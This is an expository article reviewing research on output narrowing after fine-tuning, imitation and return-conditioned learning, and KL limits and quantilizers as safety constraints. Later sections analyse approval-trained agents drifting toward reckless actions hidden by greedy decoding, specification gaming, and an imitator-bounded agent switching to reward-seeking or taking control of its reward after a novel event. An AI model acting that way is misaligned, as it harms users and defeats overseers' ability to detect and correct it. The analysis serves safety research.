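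Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to cause the narrowing. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning, the final answers were hardly more varied on most tasks, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 18%. The RL-Zero models kept their variety but solved only 50% to 61% of these problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

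### Larger models and newer models

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. The paper compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labeled features such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name. Asking for several different stories at once increased variety but didn't close the gap between base and tuned models.

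In their own training runs, Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning examples made models' output less varied. A larger model can match its examples more closely, so its output will also become less varied if the examples cover a narrow range of stories.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of size on factual writing, but also that newer models cover more than older ones. The study tested 27 tuned models released between late 2022 and 2025. Each wrote about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, in response to 200 differently worded prompts per topic. The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to split the responses into 70 million separate claims. They then grouped claims that imply each other and calculated the effective number of distinct claims per topic.

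A small sample can include nearly all of a narrow model's claims but miss many of a varied model's rarer ones, so comparing equal numbers of claims from each model would be unfair. Wright and colleagues instead estimated how much of each model's full range its sample covered, mainly from how many claims appeared only once, and reduced the samples until their coverage was equal.

The number of distinct claims rose from one generation to the next in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Medium-sized models averaged about 910 distinct claims, while small models averaged 219 more and large models 186 fewer. Giving models web pages to draw on raised the average from about 940 to about 1,600.

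For comparison, the researchers extracted claims from the top 40 Google results for each topic, which gave an effective number of 3,110. GPT-5, the most varied model, reached 2,621. Web search was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, and the true gap is probably larger because the web samples had lower coverage. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than web search, but by the measured figures it was about 16% less varied.

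This is good evidence that a set of web pages contains more distinct claims than a set of chatbot answers. But Wright and colleagues didn't check whether the claims were true, so some of the web's extra variety may be error. They also didn't test base models, so the gap between chatbots and web search doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

### Compared with people

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen, on three large opinion surveys. They asked each model to answer as a member of a group defined by characteristics such as age, sex and education, then compared its answer probabilities with the answers of real people in that group.

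Three of the four models were too narrow on all three surveys. The median ratio of people's effective choices to the model's ranged from 1.61 to 2.92, where a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many as people do. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level.

In programming, some models were too varied. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the measure of variety was the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into another's. Both Gemma models wrote programs that were less varied than people's, while both Qwen models wrote more varied ones. The median ratios of model to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

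The human programs in this comparison had all passed the problem's tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python. A model that makes many different mistakes will look more varied than people whose incorrect programs were left out, so the low ratios may reflect errors as much as a wider range of good solutions.

Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from above and below. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on each survey. But a small amount of training could first move a ratio further from 1. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 before falling.

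We would expect this in the long run, because a model that has learned the human distribution well can't be much too narrow or too varied. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where $p$ is the human distribution, $q$ is the model's, and the divergence uses natural logarithms. The divergence for a pair of independent answers is twice that for a single answer. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, such as a match, can differ between two distributions by at most the square root of half their divergence. The factors of two cancel, which gives the bound. If the divergence is 0.01, the two matching probabilities differ by at most 0.1.

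Training on more examples narrowed the models in Springer and colleagues' experiment, but it brought the models trained on survey answers closer to the human level of variety. The results are compatible because a model tends to take on the variety of its examples. Thousands of different people answered the surveys, while the usual fine-tuning data covers a narrower range than the base model can produce.

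### Default answers and answers on request

These measurements all cover what a model produces when nobody specifies a point of view. A model might favor one view by default and still express another when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training that narrows the default output also damages this ability, which they call *steerability*.

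They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side of each of six such differences. They tested the models on questions held out of the training data, including every question about work and family.

Supervised fine-tuning made the models choose the trained side on nearly all test questions early in the first pass through the data. They could still argue for or choose the other side at that point, but as training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side even when the prompt told them to follow the other one. RLHF and direct preference optimization had similar effects, which were stronger when the penalty for moving away from the base model was weaker. The models stayed steerable for longer when they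 wrote answers in their own words, but eventually they became less steerable there too.

Dierking and colleagues then asked the models to identify which answer matched a described point of view. The models usually failed this test on the same questions where steering failed, so they were mostly failing to recognize the right answer rather than refusing to give it. Training Llama 3.1 further on this identification task alone raised both identification and steering from near zero to over 90%, and the model mostly kept its trained default. The two tasks had similarly worded prompts, so part of the recovery may come from practice with the format.

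This experiment shows that a narrow default and a lack of steerability are separate problems, and that fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other. For example, some prompts drew varied jokes and poems from tuned models, which suggests that these models have a narrow default but can still be steered away from it. The experiment doesn't show how much steerability commercial models lose, because real preference tuning mixes many goals.

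### When narrowing is a loss

Much of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. Suppose it gives the right answer to a math problem half the time and each of ten wrong answers 5% of the time. The effective number of answers is about 6.3. If tuning makes the model always right, this number falls to 1, but only wrong answers have been lost.

To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise formatting instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained. The share was 57% to 64% on math, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. The rest of the drop came from removing errors. Even the narrowing among correct answers may not matter to someone who needs only one, as with a math problem.

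Narrowing matters more to someone who plans to try many times. On one programming benchmark, the Think model solved 87.7% of the problems on the first attempt and the Instruct model solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts per problem, Instruct solved more, 98.2% to Think's 95.7%.

An AI judge preferred the tuned Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The judge compared stories two at a time, so it couldn't penalize a model for giving everyone much the same story. The tuned model is therefore better for a reader who wants one story, but not for a magazine that receives a thousand of them.

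Narrowing is harder to judge on contested questions. The Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety on a set of questions about values, more than on most tasks. This is a loss if each answer presents a single view and the other views no longer appear. But a model that describes several views in every answer will also score as narrow, and those answers can be good. Similarly, a model that assigns a claim 80% probability should answer "probably" every time, which is more useful than answering "yes" in four conversations out of five and "no" in the fifth.

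The number of distinct claims a model makes also doesn't show whose views are missing. Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims to Wikipedia and found that, for five of eight countries, claims about local topics reflected the English edition significantly more than the local-language one. A model could make thousands more distinct claims without correcting that imbalance.

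## Whether copying successful runs produces good actions

Fine-tuning passes on the quality of its examples as well as their variety. Developers therefore often have a model attempt many tasks, then train an agent on only the runs that succeeded. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train language model agents. For *Marathoner* (2026), the developers had a teacher model, Kimi K3, attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs. They kept the 40,820 runs that passed every test, about a quarter of the total.

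An older version of the idea trains a model on all runs, including failures, labels each with its return, and then asks the model for actions that go with a high return. Both versions assume that the actions in successful runs are good. But some runs succeed by luck, and a policy that copies their actions can fail when it isn't lucky.

### Asking for a high return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made return-conditioned policies popular. It describes a Transformer trained on recorded runs, with each action preceded by its *return-to-go*, the total reward from that point to the end of the run. The model learns to predict the action from this number and the recent history. To use the model, someone enters a desired return, such as an expert's score. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just received from that target.

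Chen and colleagues hoped to replace reinforcement learning with ordinary prediction. Standard methods for learning from recorded data estimate the average return that follows each action, which can make training unstable. They illustrate the alternative with a graph on which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. The training data contained only random walks, but some happened to be short. When the researchers asked the model for the highest possible return from each node, it produced the shortest paths.

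On nine locomotion datasets, scored so that an expert gets 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method that estimates the value of actions, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation of all the runs averaged 46.4. On four Atari games, the Decision Transformer beat CQL in two, came close in one and did far worse in the fourth. Chen and colleagues also found that imitating only the best runs, such as the top 10%, often worked about as well as the Decision Transformer, so asking it for a high return seems to work much like copying the runs that achieved one.

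### The gamble that paid off

Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 10. The gamble's expected value is $0.1\times10-0.9\times10=-8$. Half the people in the training data gambled, and someone now asks the model for a return of 10.

As Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) write in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, a perfectly trained return-conditioned policy gives action $a$ in situation $s$ the probability

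$$P(a\mid s,g)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

where $g$ is the requested return and $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the data. The safe action never returns 10, so its probability is zero. Everyone who got 10 had gambled, so the policy gambles every time and loses 8 on average. More data wouldn't change this, and neither would a more cautious population. If only one person in a thousand had gambled, everyone who got 10 would still have been a gambler.

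Asking for a return of 1 would fix this example, but it doesn't work in general. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with three actions that are equally common in the data. One always returns 1, and another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Of the runs that returned 1, a third took this gamble. A policy asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, although it could get 1 every time by choosing the first action.

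Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's own probabilities unchanged:

$$P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,z)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $z$ is the goal. A return of 10 fails this test in the first example because the gamble always wins in runs that returned 10 but wins only a tenth of the time in reality.

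Their method, ESPER, replaces each run's return with the average return of runs in which the agent behaved similarly. A neural network first sorts the runs into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help predict what the environment does next. A cluster of only winning gambles would incur this penalty, so winning and losing gambles should end up in the same cluster. ESPER then labels each run with its cluster's average return and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on these labels. In the first example, every gamble gets the label −8 and every safe choice gets 1, so asking the policy for the highest label produces the safe action.

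Paster and colleagues tested this on the three-action game, Connect Four, and a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Some of the training data came from a player who always dropped pieces there and so sometimes won by luck. The best possible average return was 1 in every task.

| Task | Return-conditioned policy | CQL | ESPER |
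|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are the best results each method achieved. The Connect Four figure for the return-conditioned policy is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper Paster and colleagues report an average return of no more than 0.2, which corresponds to a win rate of at most 60%. ESPER did better by either figure. In 2048, giving the return-conditioned policy 20 times as much data did not improve its results, as we would expect if the request itself is the problem. However, ESPER needs a good model of the environment to distinguish luck from skill.

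### When the request works

The Decision Transformer did well in its original tests partly because they involved little luck. Paster and colleagues point out that Atari games and simulated locomotion are nearly deterministic, so an action sequence that worked once will usually work again.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues make this precise. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The environment follows a fixed rule except with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and the requested return occurs in the data with probability at least $\alpha$ from every starting point. If the program lowers the target by each reward received, the policy's average return falls short of the request by at most

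$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

In a deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy achieves what the user requests. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points in a ten-step task. For 100 steps the limit is 120 points, which is more than the highest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The $1/\alpha$ term shows why very ambitious requests are risky, since the rarer a return is in the data, the larger the share of runs that may have reached it by luck.

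The user must also know which return to request, and the data must contain complete runs that achieved it. In one of their deterministic examples, useful runs become ten times rarer with every two steps added to the task, so a 20-step version needs about ten billion runs. A method that estimates the value of each action avoids this because it can learn about each step separately.

For the same reason, return-conditioned policies generally can't combine the best parts of different runs. Suppose one run earns 10 points before a junction and 2 after it, while another earns 0 before the junction and 10 after it. A policy given a target of 12, the best recorded total, copies the first run. At the junction its remaining target is 2, so it continues with the first run's second half, although switching to the other run's would have brought the total to 20.

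In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025), Liu, Yang and colleagues change the target at each step to the best return that any recorded run achieved from that point. At the junction the target becomes 10, and the policy earns 20 in total. This works well in deterministic tasks, but where chance matters, the best recorded return may be due to luck. In the original gamble the best recorded return is 10, so the policy would still gamble.

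In experiments on benchmark data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that methods based on estimated values usually did better than return-conditioned ones. The gap was especially large in mazes, where an agent has to combine parts of different runs. The Decision Transformer did best on 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand manipulating a pen. These runs were good but not optimal, and there were too few for the simpler value-based method to train stably.

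### Keeping the successful runs

If each run simply succeeds or fails, and success is what the developers really want, luck is much less of a problem. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that copying the successful runs exactly never lowers the success rate. By Bayes' rule, the new policy is

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the old policy's success rate after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is its success rate from $s$ overall. An action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as common. In a task with a single decision, the new success rate is

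$$\sum_a\pi_+(a)\,Q(a)=V+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{V}$$

A variance can't be negative, so the success rate can't fall. Lucky successes do no harm here because a bad action succeeds less often than a good one, so the filter keeps a smaller share of the bad action's runs.

The improvement from copying successful runs can be tiny, though. Russo gives the example of two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and a policy that picks each half the time. Among the successful pulls, 50.5% came from the better machine. Copying these pulls raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the possible gain. The gain is larger when the actions differ more. Suppose a good action succeeds 99% of the time but appears in only 1% of runs, while a bad action succeeds 1% of the time and appears in the other 99%. Each action accounts for half the successes, so copying the successful runs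 raises the success rate from about 2% to 50%.

Repeating the process can make up for small steps. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated rounds approach the best policy possible with the actions that the starting policy sometimes takes. For a single decision, the probability of an action after $k$ rounds is proportional to

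$$\pi_0(a)\,Q(a)^k$$

In the example with the rare good action, a second round raises that action's share to 99%. The policy for the two slot machines needs about 230 rounds to choose the better machine 99% of the time. An action that the starting policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

These theorems assume exact copying and unlimited data. In practice, a weak model may produce too few successes to learn from. *R³L* (2026) reports that this kind of training solved 88.4% of grade-school math problems with a model of 7 billion parameters but 43.4% with one of 1.5 billion, and attributes the difference to a shortage of successful samples. The shortage can explain only part of the difference, because a smaller model would do worse anyway. GRPO, which also learns from failures, reached only 47.4% with the same small model.

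Whole-run filters also discard useful steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports a manual review of 20 agent runs, in which at most 24% of the steps in the failed runs were mistakes. It therefore uses another model to mark the steps in failed runs that are worth copying. Lucky guesses are another concern when there are few samples per problem. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) samples four solutions to each problem and favors problems where the retained solutions agree, since a guess is less likely to recur. Like other uses of self-consistency, this misses errors that the model makes every time.

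### Choosing what counts as success

Russo's guarantee is consistent with the gamble, where copying the runs that returned 10 raised the policy's chance of returning 10 from 5% to 10%. Copying them still made things much worse because only a return of 10 counted as a success, which ignores the difference between earning 1 and losing 10.

Russo describes a way to avoid this, which is to rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and count each run as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the gamble example, a loss of 10 becomes 0, a gain of 1 becomes 0.55, and a gain of 10 becomes 1. A safe run has a 55% chance of counting as a success, while a gamble has only a 10% chance. If the two are equally common at first, the gamble's share falls to about 15% after one round.

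A high threshold can still be useful because it separates good actions from mediocre ones more sharply. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5, with rewards often close to 0 or 1. Keeping only runs above a fairly high threshold improved the policy much more than using the rescaled labels did. When the threshold was too high, most of the runs kept came from volatile options that occasionally gave almost 1, and the average reward fell.

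Human approval can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an agent's runs are either careful or reckless, and raters see only the finished work. A reckless coding agent might skip its backups and finish sooner, with no visible damage at first. Reckless runs make up 5% of the data and raters approve 90% of them, while they approve 50% of the careful ones. After one round of copying approved runs, the reckless share is

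$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.5}\approx8.7\%$$

Each further round multiplies the odds of a reckless run by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If the raters don't change their standards, the shares develop as follows:

| Rounds | Reckless runs | Runs that raters approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 53.5% |
| 3 | 23.5% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 69.9% |
| 6 | 64.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 88.0% |

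Brun and Sun's theorem applies here too, but copying successful runs converges to the policy that wins the most approval, which is to act recklessly every time. The developers would see approval rise steadily from 52% to 76% over six rounds. If 20% of reckless runs and 1% of careful ones later turn out to have caused damage, the damage rate would rise from about 2% to 13% over the same rounds.

Greedy decoding could hide the shift toward recklessness and then make it sudden. If the agent's first action determines whether a run is careful or reckless, and each style has one characteristic first action, greedy decoding produces only careful runs through round five and only reckless ones from round six. A developer who tested the agent only with greedy decoding would see no recklessness until round six, when every run would be reckless. Better ratings, such as those from raters who check for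 damage a week later, would address the cause. KL limits, which keep a policy close to its starting point, would at most slow the drift.

### Averaged and idle policies

Even when every recorded run is good, plain imitation can produce bad actions. Suppose half the drivers approaching an obstacle steer 20 degrees left and half steer 20 degrees right. A policy that represents its steering as a single bell curve fits these data best with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 degrees. Its most likely action is to drive straight into the obstacle, which no driver did. Sampling from the curve isn't safe either, because 38% of samples are within 10 degrees of straight ahead. Keeping only the successful runs doesn't help, because both ways around the obstacle succeeded.

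The problem arises because the model fits a single bell curve to two separate peaks, and the curve stretches over both. A model that assigns separate probabilities to left, straight and right would avoid this problem. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from robotics in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. A robot arm can often reach the same point with its joints in different positions, but the average of those positions may not reach it.

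Newer robot policies can represent several peaks, but they don't always preserve them. Some first draw a hidden variable that can determine whether the robot goes left or right. Datres and colleagues prove that if training penalizes this variable too strongly for carrying information about the action, it no longer determines the direction. Other policies, such as diffusion models, turn random noise into actions. If a small change in the noise can cause only a small change in the action, some noise must lead to actions between left and right.

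It is less clear how often this matters. Datres and colleagues found the predicted problems in artificial navigation tasks and in a physical robot task that had two valid solutions. But the standard simulation benchmarks contained few situations with several distinct good actions, and policies that predict a single action remained competitive on them.

Cloned policies can also stall, because doing nothing is often the most common action. A policy might be trained on recordings of a driver who waits at a junction for five seconds and then sets off. At ten frames per second, the data contain 50 frames of waiting for each one of setting off. If the policy's inputs don't include what prompted the driver to go, it learns to wait with probability 0.98 at each frame. It then waits forever under greedy decoding, but only 50 frames on average under sampling, as the driver did.

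Waiting also resembles a low-entropy distractor, because there is only one way to stand still but many ways to set off. Filtering for success doesn't solve this problem, since successful drivers also wait at junctions. Giving the policy the missing information, such as a view of the approaching traffic, would solve it.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

An expert's actions are evidence about what the expert knows. A model trained on expert data learns to use this evidence, which is correct when an expert chose the actions but misleading when the model chose them itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting errors *self-delusions*.

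The simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. In the training data, an expert has been told which box has the prize and always opens it. The model hasn't been told, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because every box opened in its training data did.

Self-delusion can also lead to bad actions in a longer game. Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine $\theta$ chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. After action $a$ and outcome $o$, a model that treats its own action like an expert's updates its probabilities according to

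$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ is the false evidence. Suppose the model tries a machine and gets nothing. The probability that this machine is the best should fall from 20% to 7.7%. With the false evidence included, it rises to 33%, because an expert's choice of a machine is stronger evidence than one failure. After two more failures on the same machine, it reaches 67%.

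A model that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one 20-round run, it chose the same bad machine 19 times and won only five times. When Ortega and colleagues left out the factor, so that the model learned only from the outcomes of its actions, it found the best machine in all three of its runs. Six runs is a small sample, but the calculation explains the difference.

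The same mechanism helps explain the gamble. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a target return is also an action, and that conditioning on it gives the model false information about the world. Requesting a return of 10 doesn't change the odds, but the model predicts as if the gamble were sure to win. They note that the problem is small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Otherwise, recordings alone generally can't correct it. Their solution requires an expert who can say what the right action would have been in situations the model reaches by itself.

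In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues extend the argument to evidence of skill. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round gives a 50% chance of winning whatever follows, and anything else loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart.

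A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it starts with a diamond, it always chooses the other two correctly, because every winner who started that way did. It makes its first choice as if a random player would make the later ones. The model wins two-thirds of its games, more than the random players' 37.5% but less than the 100% it could get by always starting with a diamond.

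Training the model on its own winning games corrects this. The model then plays well after a first diamond, so more of its wins start with a diamond, and the probability of opening with one rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after one round of training and 2/3 after two. Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on tic-tac-toe, using a small model trained on every possible game. When conditioned on winning, the model averaged 0.71 points per game playing first against a random opponent, with a draw worth half a point. After two rounds of training on its own games, it averaged 0.83.

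This remedy amounts to repeated success conditioning, so it makes an agent better at whatever the developers count as success. An agent trained for approval could learn longer reckless plans that it had previously avoided because the people in its data rarely carried them out well. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes deliberately leave such handicaps in place to limit what a powerful agent can do. Leaving an agent too cautious seems safer than leaving it self-deluded, since an agent that wrongly expects its actions to succeed may do more damage than one that doubts its skill.

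## Whether staying close to a model of good behavior keeps an agent safe

An agent trained for approval can become more reckless while its ratings rise. Developers could limit the damage by letting it seek reward only while it stays close to a policy they trust, such as the behavior of careful human workers. Preference tuning does a weak version of this by penalizing the agent for moving away from a reference model. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced systems that only imitate would probably not cause human extinction. The hope is that an agent held close to such an imitator would be nearly as safe and do better work.

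### What a KL limit rules out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, criticize this approach but first explain its appeal. Suppose an agent may do anything to raise its reward as long as its KL divergence from a trusted policy over a whole run stays below a fixed limit. That limit also caps how much evidence, on average, an observer could gather from the run that the agent was not the trusted policy.

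If the trusted policy never takes some action, the agent can't take it either, because the divergence would be infinite. If the trusted policy causes some event with probability $p$, a budget of $b$ limits the agent's probability $x$ of causing it:

$$x\ln\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}\le b$$

With natural logarithms, the budget is in *nats*, each about 1.44 bits. A budget of 0.1 nats keeps the probability of a one-in-a-billion disaster below 0.7%.

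Other measures of closeness can be much worse. The *total variation distance* between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.05, an agent could use 5% of its runs to do something the trusted policy never does. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, which may be the actions to worry about if the reward is flawed.

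### Quantilizers

A KL budget limits an average, so an agent can still make a few very rare actions much more common. A *quantilizer* has a stricter limit. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer starts from a distribution $\gamma$ over ordinary actions, such as what people do in the same situation. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the best fraction $q$, in proportion to their original probabilities. In practice, one could sample 1,000 ordinary plans, score them, and choose one of the top ten at random.

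Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ of the probability multiplies the probability of each remaining action by $1/q$, so the quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ of any action is at most $\gamma(a)/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac{1}{q}\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

Suppose one in 100,000 ordinary trading plans causes a market crash that costs other people $1 billion, so the average harm is $10,000 per plan. With $q=0.01$, the expected harm is at most $1 million per plan, even if all the plans that cause a crash are in the top 1%. If the most profitable plan required a crash, an agent that always picks that plan would cause one every time.

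The bound holds for every possible harm, so nobody has to list the harms in advance. No strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected reward than a quantilizer. If a strategy made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, it would break the bound for a harm that only this action causes. A quantilizer maximizes expected reward within that limit by making the highest-scoring actions $1/q$ times as likely.

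A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ has a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, from ordinary behavior. A KL limit of the same size allows much more:

| Probability under the trusted policy | Highest probability with a KL limit of 4.6 nats | Highest probability with a 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 38% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a billion | 25% | 0.00001% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

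The same limit applies to good ideas. If one ordinary plan in a million contains a brilliant solution, the 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it on each attempt.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If an agent writes a program of 100 characters and quantilizes each character separately with $q=0.5$, a particular program can become up to $2^{100}$ times as likely as before. The agent could write malware this way without choosing any unusual characters. Quantilizing whole programs avoids this but requires the agent to compare complete programs. Repeatedly copying approved runs has a similar problem. Ten rounds that each keep half of the runs can make a behavior up to about 1,000 times as common.

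MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose 90% of ordinary runs have a hidden benefit of 10 that the reward leaves out, and the other 10% have a hidden harm of 90. These effects cancel on average, so imitating people does no net hidden harm. But if the harmful runs earn the highest rewards, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses only those. Its expected harm of 90 is within the bound, which allows ten times the ordinary average of 9, but it gets none of the benefits that offset the harm in ordinary behavior.

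Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was for it to stay up and move forward. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the rewards exploited the flaws, and quantilizers trained on the best-scoring human runs did better.

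The quantilizers had more trouble beating plain imitation of the human runs. With the hopping robot, a 0.01-quantilizer that learned from the top 1% of about 3,800 runs clearly beat imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the tested quantilizers only approximated the ideal one and learned from a limited number of runs.

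### Close to a model of the trusted policy

These guarantees assume that the agent stays close to the trusted human policy itself, but developers usually have only a model trained to imitate it. Staying close to that model may not keep the agent close to the trusted policy, even if the model is a close imitation, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the *triangle inequality*. Ordinary distances do, so if the agent is close to the model and the model is close to the policy, the agent must be fairly close to the policy.

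Suppose careful people never delete a client's records without a backup, but a model of them deletes records without one in 1% of runs. The divergence from the people to the model is only 0.01 nats, so the model is excellent by the standard of ordinary training. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because the agent sometimes does what they never do. If skipping backups earns more reward, the agent can also raise the rate from 1% to 50% while diverging from the model by about 1.6 nats.

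Imitation training only makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted}\,\|\,\text{model})$ small, while the limit on the agent controls $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{model})$. Safety depends on $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{trusted})$, which neither of them limits.

A quantilizer based on the model has the same weakness. With $q=0.01$, it samples from the top-scoring 1% of the model's runs, so it could skip the backup every time even if the model skips it in only 1% of runs.

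### Why simple behavior is cheap

Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator can give bad actions enough probability that an agent required to stay close to it can still take them. Their imitator uses *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical method that considers every computer program that might describe how the trusted people act. A program of $L$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-L}$, so simpler descriptions count for more. Programs then gain or lose weight depending on how well they predict what the people do, and the imitator averages their predictions by weight.

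Any program that has predicted the people well can be extended with an instruction to stop acting like them after some event $E$ that has never happened before, and then do whatever brings nearly the highest possible reward. If it takes $\Delta$ bits to add this instruction, including descriptions of the event, the reward function, the target score and a search procedure, the longer program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight.

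Because $E$ has never happened, the two programs have made the same predictions so far, and no amount of past data can have changed their relative weight. The same is true of every other program and its altered version, so the altered programs together hold at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. When $E$ happens, the imitator gives every possible future at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy $\pi^*$ gives it. Therefore

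$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\text{imitator})\le\Delta\ln 2$$

in nats. (The published theorem divides by $\ln 2$ instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.)

If the addition takes 1,000 bits, switching to the reward-seeking policy adds at most 693 nats of divergence from the model over the rest of the agent's lifetime. Over a million tokens, that is an average of at most 0.0007 nats per token. The agent can imitate people without diverging until $E$ happens, then use its whole divergence budget on the switch.

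More training data helps only by making simple events familiar, and there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. Reaching step one trillion, for instance, is easy to describe but new when the agent first gets there. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. Developers therefore can't safely do much to loosen the limit on how far the agent may depart from the imitator as the imitator sees more data.

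The theorem is worrying only if nearly maximal reward requires bad behavior. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a capable agent that could take control of its own reward. The theorem also shows only that a reward-seeking policy exists close to the model of good behavior, not that training would find it. Setting the limit on divergence from the model below what a switch to that policy requires could still prevent the switch, but it might also prevent much of the useful improvement.

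### The silent teacher

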